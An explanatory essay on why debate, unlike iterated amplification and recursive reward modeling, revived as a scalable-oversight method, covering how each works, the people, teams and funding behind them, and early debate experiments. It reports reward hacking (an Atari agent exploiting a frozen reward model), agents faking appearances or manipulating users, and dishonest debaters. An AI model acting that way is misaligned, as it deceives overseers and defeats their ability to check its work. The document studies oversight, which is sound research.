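# Why iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling saw no revival comparable to debate's

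## The three proposals and how each was meant to work

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how a weaker overseer, human or AI, can supervise a system whose work it could not judge unaided. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for doing this. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. In iterated amplification, an overseer solves hard tasks with help from copies of a model, a new model learns to match the result, and the cycle repeats. In recursive reward modeling, people evaluate each new system with help from systems they trained earlier in the same way.

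Work on debate died down after Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano posted a progress report in 2020, but it later revived. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), from Google DeepMind, developed new theory for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, made debate central to an argument that a company might one day make for the safety of an AI research agent. Another theory paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, followed in 2026. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling had no comparable revival under their own names. This is odd because the three proposals are so similar on paper that some of their inventors expected them to succeed or fail together.

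### The technique they were meant to extend

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward whatever raised the number. This suits Go or Atari games, which come with a score, but a task like writing a good business plan has no score function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses human judgments instead. People look at samples of the agent's behavior and give feedback, often by saying which of two samples they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then supplies the agent's reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what the agent should achieve from how it should achieve it. Because people specify only what to achieve, they can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves.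 The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it for many tasks that matter.

The reward model is only an approximation, and agents exploit its errors. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward it predicted kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. Raising the measured reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking. The usual remedy is to keep collecting human feedback while the agent trains, so that people can notice this behavior and rate it poorly.

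That remedy needs people who can spot the trick, and for some work they can't. Leike and colleagues list as examples machine code, the layout of a corporate network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the consequences arrive years later. In such cases developers tend to use something they can measure instead, such as reported user satisfaction. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, warn that an agent that strongly optimizes such a proxy may end up maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating its users.

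To compare the proposals, suppose a city engineer has a 200-page technical report that concludes an old bridge can carry heavier trucks for another twenty years. She wants to know whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but she has only an afternoon, and a proper check would take weeks and require metallurgy she never learned. Suppose also that the conclusion does not follow, because the fatigue calculation depends on a table on page 143 that gives corrosion rates for a different grade of steel from the one in the bridge. If she trains an AI system by approving whichever assessments look right to her, it will learn to write assessments that look right to someone who has not noticed the error.

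### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a short zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and state an answer, which may be the same, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the transcript and picks a winner, with instructions to favor, roughly, whoever said the most useful true thing. Developers train the agents by self-play, as with the Go program AlphaZero. Copies of one network take both sides, and training strengthens whatever wins. To save human time, a reward model trained on a sample of human verdicts can judge most of the games.

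Debate training produces one network that answers questions, and after training it can do so without holding a debate. The hope is that training has made an honest answer the network's best opening move in a debate.

The engineer's report is too long to show a judge in full, so the agents reveal small pieces of it, and the rules have to guarantee that each revealed passage is genuine. Irving and colleagues call the agents Alice and Bob. Alice says that the conclusion follows. Bob says that it does not, because the fatigue calculation uses corrosion rates for the wrong steel. Alice replies that the two grades corrode at about the same rate. Bob reveals the heading of the table on page 143, the line in chapter 1 that names the bridge's steel, and a sentence from an appendix showing that the two rates differ widely. The engineer has now read perhaps half a page of the report, and she can declare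 Bob the winner.

The judge is confident even though she has followed only one line of argument to its end, without surveying the considerations for and against. Her verdict rests on the assumption that Alice was a strong debater who wanted to win, and so would have used a better reply if one had existed. Similarly, an amateur Go player who could never evaluate the opening can still watch two professionals finish a game and count the score. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments about a question as an enormous tree, with a debate tracing a single path down it. Debates can therefore be short, but a transcript proves little if the players are weak.

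Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, and they give several reasons for doubt. One is that judges may prefer what they already believe. Another is that some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, with no single decisive one. A debater can summarize the evidence and invite the opponent to attack any piece of it. This works well when the pieces roughly add up, but Irving and colleagues were not sure that it gives the right result in general. The wrong steel on page 143 is an easy case for debate, while a report in which forty estimates are each slightly too optimistic would be much harder.

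The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In this argument, a program that runs in polynomial time stands in for the human judge, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can settle only the questions in the class P. If one agent gives it a proposed solution to check, it can settle those in the larger class NP. For example, finding a route that passes through every town on a map exactly once may take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. If a second agent can object to the first agent's proposal, most theorists believe the program can settle still more questions, and that each further round of reply extends its reach again. Irving and colleagues observe that with a polynomial number of rounds and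 perfect play on both sides, the program can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Their example of counting primes shows how debate lets a judge settle a claim too large to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, which is too many numbers for the judge to check. She must also state how many of those primes lie below half a billion. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it, Bob points again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over one number, which the judge tests. If her original total was false, Alice loses, and the judge has only had to add, subtract and test that one number.

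This is a theorem about a heavily idealized game, and Irving and colleagues say they mean it as an analogy. Their point was that supervision need not be the bottleneck, and they did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later pointed out that the 2018 framework assumed the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater can do. Bob, for example, cannot begin the halving unless he can find out which half is false.

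### Iterated amplification

Amplification relies on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small tasks, each solvable by somebody who does not know the whole. The research organization Ought studied this hypothesis directly, and its *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to work on a problem and 100 assistants who are each as able as you. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes to think, but they work so fast that their answers appear the moment you delegate. That gives you 25 extra hours of thinking. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the second layer adds another 2,500 hours. The open question is which problems this arrangement could solve, given that nobody in it thinks for more than fifteen minutes.

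Christiano and colleagues turn the arrangement into a training method. They call the overseer H and the model X. In the amplification step, H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these answers the original question. They write Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and the copies of X. In the distillation step, X learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict the team's answer from the question alone. The improved X then serves as the assistant in the next round, which makes the team a little better.

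At first X answers at random and is no help to H. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones for X to answer, so X learns to answer the harder questions too, and the process repeats. At each stage, H and the copies of X together do modestly better than X alone, and X is trained to match them. The team does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues remark that ten copies working together would still provide a usable training signal if they did only 10 percent better than one copy.

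Having a person answer every training question would be far too slow, so the design includes a network, H′, that learns to imitate how the human overseer, H, decides what to ask and how to combine the answers. Four processes run at the same time. The first records H working through questions with X, and the second trains H′ on those records. The third uses H′ in place of H to produce a much larger set of questions and answers, and the fourth trains X on that set. Imitating H's decisions should take much less data than learning the whole task, because H only splits questions and assembles answers.

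In the bridge report example, the engineer plays H. She asks which results the conclusion depends on, and a copy of X names the fatigue calculation. She asks which data went into the calculation, then which steel the table on page 143 describes, then which steel the bridge contains. Each copy looks up only the part of the report it needs. Christiano and colleagues had roughly this kind of use in mind, and mention questions about a hundred-page design document that H never reads in full. The two answers about steel disagree, so the engineer concludes that the report fails. After training on enough reports, X gives that verdict directly. Training does not preserve the engineer's sequence of questions, and X may well reach the answer by a quite different route.

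In this version, the mistake came out because she happened to ask a question that compared the two grades of steel. Nobody was looking for it, whereas Bob had a reason to look in the debate. An engineer who split problems differently might have asked forty sensible questions and missed it, at least until X became good enough to suggest questions of its own.

The ideal behind all this is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose a person can put questions to a machine, and the machine answers exactly as she would if she too had such a machine. She is then consulting a perfect model of herself, which consults a perfect model of herself, without end. Christiano set out the idea in *Humans consulting HCH*, offering it as the best precisely specified account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he also called it pretty problematic. For the engineer, HCH's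 verdict on the report is the one she would reach with the help of unlimited copies of herself, all competent and each with no more than an afternoon to work.

No one can build HCH itself, because, as a reader commenting on *Humans consulting HCH* noted, if you define it level by level, each level needs its own round of training, and the limit would take infinitely many. Iterated amplification approximates it over successive cycles. After one cycle X imitates the engineer, after two it imitates the engineer helped by imitations of herself, and if all goes well, as Christiano and colleagues put it, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The case for safety is that a tree made entirely of well-meaning people should give well-meant answers, and that a faithful approximation of the tree should too. Both claims are open to dispute. So is factored cognition itself,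 which the experiments in the 2018 paper could not test because they used a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues stay closer to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. They propose first training an agent, A₁, with a reward model on a task narrow enough for people to judge unaided. A₁ then helps people evaluate a second agent, A₂, whose task is too hard for them to judge alone. Their assisted judgments train a new reward model, which is used to train A₂. A₂ then helps people evaluate A₃, and so on. For the scheme to work, helping with evaluation must be easier at every stage than the task the new agent is learning.

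Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Nobody wants to read thousands of bad novels to grade them, but other agents could summarize the plot, check the grammar, track character development and assess the prose. Most educated people could judge whether those agents had done their work properly. The reader then grades the novel with the agents' help.

In the bridge report example, A₂ should write a two-page assessment with reasons rather than give a bare yes or no. Leike and colleagues concede that evaluating a yes-or-no answer is not generally easier than producing one, since checking it more or less requires working it out yourself. They think evaluating becomes easier than producing again once the agent has to explain its answer. A₁ has already learned to check whether a cited table supports the sentence that cites it, a task the engineer can grade in a few minutes. Suppose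 A₂'s assessment is that the report is sound. A₁ checks the steps A₂ relied on and flags page 143, and the engineer marks the assessment down. Over many reports, the reward model picks up the pattern and A₂ learns to catch such problems before anyone flags them. A₂ might then help her evaluate A₃, an agent that writes engineering reports from scratch.

The engineer divides only the work of evaluating the task, not the task itself. That division has to be complete, because if no helper checks some aspect, A₂ can optimize it in any direction, including ones she would hate. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

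As the chain grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluating and relies more on agents. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports. They leave open the important question of whether mistakes accumulate. If A₁ misses one bad table in fifty, A₂ will learn that some bad tables are acceptable, and A₂ then helps train A₃. If training can reduce such errors, the whole chain is sound by an argument like mathematical induction, but otherwise the errors get worse with each step.

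### How close the proposals are, and where they part

Irving and colleagues report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. They note that the two proposals correspond to two standard definitions of PSPACE, debate to the one based on adversarial games of limited length and amplification to the one based on recursion of limited depth. Their components also correspond. The debater who defends an answer matches the model that gives answers in amplification, and the judge matches the human who assembles the subanswers. Only the questioner differs in kind. In amplification it imitates a human's subquestions, while in debate it is an opponent who gains by finding a flaw in the answer. Training amplification's questioner adversarially would therefore turn it into something close to debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), by other researchers,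 also describes debate, factored cognition and amplification as closely related.

Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. Christiano agreed. He saw amplification as a general framework that combines a procedure for making an agent more capable with a procedure for training an efficient agent from a stronger expert, and recursive reward modeling supplied both. As he understood it, though, the DeepMind authors had come to the idea mostly on their own. Leike's recollection supports that, since he and his coauthors had at first taken amplification to mean imitating an expert's reasoning step by step, which their paper treats as a separate alternative.

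Leike also described evaluation in a form that closely resembles debate. One agent proposes a plan x, another names the worst weakness y it can find, and the human decides whether the plan survives the objection. The first agent tries to make ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) true, meaning that there is a plan x that passes for every objection y, and the second tries to make it false. This is a two-move debate, though Leike added some differences: judgments need not be a simple pass or fail, the human stays closer to the process, and the exchange is not limited to text. Christiano did not count debate as an instance of his framework, at least on its face, but he and Irving both thought the two were so nearly equivalent that probably either both would work or neither would.

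If that is right, the remaining differences between the proposals are in engineering. These differences matter a good deal for who could do what with each proposal.

The three proposals use different training signals. A debater learns only from whether it won or lost the game, and can discover arguments that no human would have produced. The model in amplification learns to reproduce a full written answer, and an agent in recursive reward modeling learns from a score on a finished piece of work. Debate and recursive reward modeling therefore search for whatever the judge or the reward model rewards, which risks reward hacking, whereas the simple form of amplification only imitates. Christiano and colleagues suspected, however, that many important applications of amplification would also need a learned reward. Amplification and debate also handle subquestions differently. In amplification,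 an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion with no position on the larger question to defend, while a debater answers subquestions in defense of a position it has already taken.

Debate also needs fewer steps than amplification. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. If the judge can compare any two places, a debate needs only two moves. One agent names a destination, and the other names a better one if it can. An amplification tree must compare the candidates in successive layers, and the number of layers grows with the length of the list.

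The proposals also differed in how much had to be built before anyone could try them. A single debate is a complete example of the method, even when people play every role. Irving and colleagues set up a website where two people who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, before a judge who could see only one pixel from each of them. They also ran a version with handwritten digits, in which the debaters were search procedures that chose which pixels to reveal, not trained networks. The judge was an image classifier, which named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six, with the dishonest one committed in advance to one false digit, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the games. Handwritten digits are very different from bridge reports, but the debate proposal already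 included an experimental result.

Amplification is more awkward to try out than debate. Barnes, who ran debates between people while she was at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that acting out an amplification tree with 30 nodes takes 30 different people, because none of them may know the whole context, whereas a debate over the same tree takes two debaters and a judge. A tree of people also tests only factored cognition, and testing whether the training works requires running the cycle. Because the model X starts from nothing, the first turn shows only that it can copy a person's easy answers. The first turn of recursive reward modeling is plain reward modeling, which DeepMind and OpenAI were already doing. Its distinctive step comes with the second agent. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow from one agent to the next, and answering that question requires a third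 agent.

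## People, teams and money behind each proposal, 2018 to 2026

In the spring of 2020 the three proposals still had roughly equal standing. Hubinger named all of them as "major contenders" in the abstract of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Google DeepMind's plan for its safety research, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has several pages on debate and one six-sentence paragraph covering both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling.

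### What would count as a revival

Revival here means that researchers returned to a proposal, under its own name, after a quiet period. The evidence for one is new experiments that test the proposal by name, new theory about it, and a team whose job includes working on it. Funding is weaker evidence, because a grant to a research organization usually pays for many things at once. The definition requires the original name because an idea can survive under another label, and people relabel ideas and abandon them for different reasons. A looser definition would hide which of the two happened.

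DeepMind cites eight reports of debate experiments from 2022 to 2024, as well as the 2023 theory of doubly-efficient debate, but nothing later than 2018 on iterated amplification or recursive reward modeling. This count is rough and biased, because a team that has already chosen debate will know the debate literature best. Still, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also reviews earlier experiments only on debate, though it lists amplification and reward modeling among the proposed methods. *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025) puts iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among techniques "proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks".

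OpenAI had claimed otherwise about recursive reward modeling three years earlier. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes the company's main direction as based on recursive reward modeling and gives three examples, all on fairly realistic tasks. One model wrote chapter summaries to help people judge a summary of a whole book, another browsed the web for quotes to help people check facts, and a third wrote critical comments on summaries. The disagreement is about how to classify this work. DeepMind puts the comment-writing model under "critique", which it treats as the step before debate, while *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* lists it separately as "self-critique". Whether anyone tested recursive reward modeling after 2018 therefore depends partly on how the papers are classified.

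Theorists meanwhile kept working on debate. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, a version designed to handle obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can find. In 2026 Irving and others founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research whose work includes debate. The table compares the proposals.

| Evidence | Debate | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
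|---|---|---|---|
| New experiments | Eight reports, 2022 to 2024 | No realistic test by October 2025, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* | Assisted evaluation at OpenAI by August 2022, which others later filed under critique |
| New theory | Doubly-efficient debate, 2023; prover-estimator debate, 2025; *Debate is efficient with your time*, 2026 | DeepMind's 2025 plan cites nothing after 2018 | DeepMind's 2025 plan cites nothing after 2018 |
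| Teams | DeepMind, 2025; UK AI Security Institute, 2025; Resolution, 2026, within one research area | Ought, until it turned to its product Elicit; Resolution, 2026, within one research area | OpenAI's alignment team, 2022; its successor did not use the name in 2023 |
| Money | A UK fund's request for debate experiments; an unstated share of Resolution's 2026 grant | An unstated share of Resolution's 2026 grant | None under the name; in 2023 OpenAI promised computing power to a program that included AI-assisted evaluation |

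Debate clearly meets the criteria for experiments, theory and teams. Its funding is harder to determine because none of the large grants is for debate alone.

### What the research plans name

In August 2022 an outside observer would probably have expected recursive reward modeling to do best of the three proposals. In a plan published that month, OpenAI named all three as techniques it wanted to use to extend human supervision to harder tasks, and recursive reward modeling was the one it was actively pursuing. Leike was the first of the plan's three authors. The plan had three parts: training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate, and training models to do alignment research. Recursive reward modeling belonged to the second.

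Eleven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, with four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to date. The announcement uses none of the three names, only the general term "scalable oversight", which it explains as using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. Recursive reward modeling has the same central idea but applies it recursively.

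The missing names are weak evidence on their own. The text was partly a job advertisement aimed at machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and a list of rival proposals might have put them off. Debate had also disappeared from the text, even though other groups were already experimenting with it.

DeepMind's plan is more informative because it gives reasons. It uses the term amplified oversight for roughly what others call scalable oversight, and presents the methods as a sequence in which each step addresses a weakness of the one before. The first steps are human demonstrations and human ratings. When the outputs become too hard to rate, a model writes critiques to help. People may then be unable to tell whether a critique is right, so another model criticizes the critique, and the result is a debate. The plan covers amplification and recursive reward modeling separately,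 after this sequence, under the heading "Other recursive AI assistance", and notes one difficulty with each. In amplification, the person at first has to do the work of combining the subanswers. In recursive reward modeling, someone has to decide which simpler problems the helper agents should learn.

DeepMind gives two reasons for concentrating on debate. The theory of debate lets researchers study some questions before superhuman AI exists, and language models let them study others by experiment. But DeepMind contrasts debate with weak-to-strong generalization, in which developers accept flawed supervision and adjust the training so that the model generalizes well from it. It never explains why it prefers debate to amplification. The theoretical reason does not obviously favor debate over amplification, because the 2018 complexity argument covered both. It favors debate more clearly if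 DeepMind had in mind the theory that its own researchers had added to debate since 2023.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made debate even more prominent. In May 2025, its alignment team published a research agenda that used debate as the worked example. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, grouped the agenda with the team's other posts under the title "Debate Sequence". The agenda also mentions the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, and Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. It doesn't mention iterated amplification or recursive reward modeling.

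Debate suited this team's method, which is to take an alignment proposal, write down the argument a developer would need to make for a system's safety, and look for gaps. The team then tries to turn each gap into a problem that a specialist in an existing field, such as complexity theory, could solve with a grant. For debate, the developer would have to show that training taught the systems to play the game well, that good play earns its reward by being correct, that the systems behave similarly once in use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. Only the second claim depends much on the details of debate, and the others would come up for almost any training method, including amplification.

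A reader made a similar point in a comment on the agenda. They did not expect debate to succeed, but were glad that the work would still produce subproblems useful more broadly. The team agreed in its reply that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. So debate's new prominence comes partly from its use in organizing research on general problems.

The institute did not claim that debate works, either. According to the agenda, existing theory predicts that debate will fail to produce approximately honest systems unless someone solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. Buhl called the safety case's overall argument "not strong with current techniques". The team still chose debate, partly because it could state these problems precisely enough for other people to work on them.

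Amplification reappeared in 2026, when Resolution described scalable oversight in its launch post as the complexity theory and experimental study of "amplification, debate, scientist AI". Recursive reward modeling is missing from that list. Irving also mentioned amplification in his interview with 80,000 Hours, as another method that obfuscated arguments could defeat. The people who write about debate still treat amplification as a related method, much as they did in 2018, but it has no team of its own.

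### Who carried debate

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, and the debate paper followed in 2018. He told 80,000 Hours that he hired Barnes, whose experiments at OpenAI uncovered the obfuscated arguments problem. He then moved to DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot trained mostly to answer factual questions. DeepMind was recruiting for a Scalable Alignment Team, whose task was to make capable agents do what people want even when people have trouble knowing what that is. That description covers all of scalable oversight and does not commit the team to debate.

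For a while, debate produced little even though Irving, its best-known advocate, was at a wealthy laboratory. Between the 2020 progress report and the DeepMind theory paper of 2023, the experiments came mostly from Samuel Bowman's group at New York University. Parrish and colleagues ran two studies in 2022 with human debaters and judges, but the judges' accuracy did not improve significantly in either. The group continued with another human study by Michael and colleagues in 2023, and in 2024 Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to debate. A university group could take up the idea with a public set of reading-comprehension questions and some paid participants, without Irving or a laboratory's largest model.

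DeepMind's commitment to debate grew later and continued after Irving left. He had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist, before DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would focus mainly on debate. DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team has since trained models through debate. The institute's alignment team was still new in April 2025, when *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described its work as writing safety cases and funding other researchers. Irving left the institute in 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that he did so because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States.

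Resolution, which first launched as Sequent, combined part of the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Its founding team includes Irving and Jacob Pfau from the institute, and more of their colleagues were to follow. The institute's 2025 program and Resolution's 2026 program involve largely the same people, so they should not be counted as two independent decisions to back debate. DeepMind's commitment is more independent, although Irving had worked there too. The New York group is the clearest example of people who took up debate without him.

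### How much of the money is for debate

The institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Resolution puts its size at £30 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts it at more than £27 million and announces a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. Their subjects include complexity theory, economics and game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography.

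Some of this money was explicitly available for debate research. Among its research questions, UK AISI asked for an experiment on cross-examination, a rule that Barnes and Christiano added in 2020 to stop debaters from winning through ambiguous language. Later human studies had left the rule out, so nobody knew whether its benefit would replicate. The institute also noted that nobody had tested prover-estimator debate in practice. In a separate report, UK AISI listed debate among the existing alignment methods it wanted to fund work on improving, alongside formal approaches to interpretability and guarantees about a system's worst-case behavior. This was not a £30 million debate program, but a researcher with a good idea for a debate experiment had an obvious place to apply.

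Resolution's grant is much larger, at $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base amount, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. A small part of the base is for grants to other groups. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

Debate accounts for an unknown and probably modest share. The launch post describes five research areas:

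- scalable oversight, which covers amplification, debate and Scientist AI;
- learning theory, which studies how neural networks come to behave as they do;
- heuristic arguments, which aim at a mechanistic understanding of what models know;
- game theory, including the study of idealized agents;
- personas, or the clusters of traits that tend to occur together in a model's behavior.

Resolution has not published how it will divide the grant among the five areas. If it split the base equally among them, and the oversight share equally among the three methods, debate would receive about $7 million. This is only an illustration, since Irving said in the interview that the areas need not be the same size. Oversight may well get more than a fifth because he has worked on it for so long, but other areas are growing quickly. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a five-person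 group that will seek new theory for understanding minds, in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Irving's commitment has broadened since 2018. When he had to guess which alignment technique would eventually work, he chose a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight. The grant is good evidence that debate has experienced staff at a securely funded organization, but not that a funder valued debate at $160 million.

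### Where Christiano, Leike and Ought went

Irving recalled in the interview that when he joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down schemes for breaking reasoning into parts. Language models could not yet do much with them. Around that time Christiano and Alec Radford tried training a language model with human feedback, but it did not work. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded ARC. He later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

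ARC's first major subject was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. DeepMind's plan describes this work as suggesting that better human oversight may not be enough. If so, the problem affects debate as well as amplification. Christiano has also given technical reasons for doubting amplification. The same plan cites his 2020 proposal for training a model to generalize from data as a person would, without relying on human labels for each case, so his interests had started to shift while he was still at OpenAI, around the time he and Barnes wrote up the obstacle that had stopped their work on debate.

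Leike, by contrast, took recursive reward modeling with him from DeepMind to OpenAI. In 2022 he began a series of blog posts on the approach to alignment he found most exciting. His summaries of them appear with *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*. The first post argues for recursive reward modeling. The second argues that researchers do not have to solve alignment once and for all, because a less ambitious system could be enough. A later post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, describes the aim as a system that can make more progress on alignment than its makers can.

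OpenAI wrote in its 2022 plan that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was likely to be very difficult. It thought a system that does alignment research should be easier to align than one much smarter than people, because it would only need to match people in the relevant fields. Human researchers would then spend more of their time reviewing the system's research, which OpenAI believed was much easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance.

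That last step still relies on what recursive reward modeling was supposed to provide. Leike had given assisted evaluation a smaller role but had not said that it had failed. The 2018 proposal called for a long chain of agents. If the goal is a single research system of about human ability, one or two rounds of assistance might be enough, and that system would be partly responsible for its successors. This would explain why Leike dropped the word "recursive" but kept AI-assisted evaluation in the plan, though he does not give it as his reason.

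The Superalignment team collapsed in 2024, well after the name had disappeared from OpenAI's plans, so Leike's departure cannot have caused this. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and still thinks that building a trustworthy alignment researcher is much easier than aligning superhuman systems directly. He conceded that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman.

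The name "recursive reward modeling" may have been easy to drop anyway. In *New safety research agenda*, a discussion of the 2018 paper, one reader asked what the paper proposed that was new, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Researchers who later trained a model to write critiques had little reason to use the name rather than describe their work more plainly.

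Ought gave up factored cognition after studying it for several years. By 2022 it was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarize academic papers, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate company. Ought presented Elicit as a continuation of its earlier goals. Elicit broke research tasks into steps that a person could inspect, and Ought argued that supervising how a system reaches an answer is safer than rewarding the answer alone.

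As a product, however, Elicit succeeds if it gives customers the right papers and accurate summaries, which it could do even if the factored cognition hypothesis were false. This suggests that Ought was under commercial pressure to put less work into testing the hypothesis, but that is an inference, and Ought did not say that it had stopped caring about it. Ought's move to a product left iterated amplification without the one organization set up largely to test its main assumption.

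### Did the other two proposals lack a champion?

Debate may have had the stronger revival partly because Irving kept working on it, while Christiano left amplification and Leike left recursive reward modeling. OpenAI researchers invented debate, but Irving moved to DeepMind, and by 2025 debate was DeepMind's main approach to scalable oversight. DeepMind researchers invented recursive reward modeling, but Leike moved to OpenAI, where it had become the main approach before then. Where a proposal gets attention evidently depends a lot on who works there.

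Christiano and Leike both held influential positions, so obscurity or lack of power cannot explain why iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling faded. Christiano went on to run an institute and then held a senior government post. Leike jointly led a team that was promised a fifth of OpenAI's secured computing power, more than debate had ever had behind it. Even with such a powerful advocate, recursive reward modeling did not flourish in 2023, and an announcement Leike wrote that year no longer mentioned it by name.

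Research on debate continued even when some of the people who started it turned to other work. Christiano, who also co-wrote the original debate paper, stopped working on debate. Barnes went on to found METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and Irving spent part of the quiet period on chatbots. During those years a university group kept running experiments, and DeepMind remained interested in debate after Irving left.

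Christiano and Leike seem to have changed subjects more because of how they judged the problem than because of changes in employment. Christiano was already exploring other approaches in 2020, the year before he founded ARC, which suggests that his doubts came before the move. His departure then probably made amplification's position worse, because few other people had as much reason to answer the objections to it. Leike's stated reason was a change of goal. He kept the part of recursive reward modeling that the new goal required and stopped using the name. He may also have privately doubted that a long chain of evaluators would stay reliable, but his published reasons do not depend on that doubt.

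The problem of obfuscated arguments had halted OpenAI's debate work by 2020, yet Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had not fully understood it until a couple of years earlier. Understanding it sooner might have discouraged him, though he did not say so. By the time of the interview, he was describing the problem as an unsolved obstacle to every form of scalable oversight and building an organization to work on it.

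This gave debate much better prospects of repair than amplification. Debate had a serious known flaw, but someone wanted to fix it and could recruit complexity theorists to help. Amplification's inventor was also its most informed critic, and he worked on other theory instead. That work has done well. UK AISI's list of open problems includes some from ARC, one of them from a 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and one of Resolution's five areas is heuristic arguments, the line of research ARC took up.

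## Testing debate with existing language models

Researchers could also test debate with existing language models, an advantage that did not depend on who was working on it. Once models could argue in readable prose, anyone with access to one could stage a debate and check whether the judge reached the right answer. Most of these tests left out the training that the 2018 proposal called for, but researchers could still publish the results and disagree about them.

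### How a single debate becomes an experiment

To test debate, a researcher has two copies of the same model defend opposite answers to a question before a judge. The researcher knows the correct answer and uses it to score the verdict, but the judge isn't told it. The judge must lack some knowledge or ability that the debaters have, because a judge who could answer alone would not need the debate. The researcher must also compare the result with how well the judge does after talking to only one model, since the judge might do just as well that way.

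Most of the early studies took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them old science fiction stories. Several used only the hard questions, which most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but get right when they can take as long as they like. An ordinary model that has read the story can serve as the expert if the judge never sees it. Because the stories are fiction, the judge can't rely on general knowledge.

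Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, since a consultant assigned a wrong answer deliberately tries to make it sound true. The even split makes the scores comparable, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time in both consultancy and debate.

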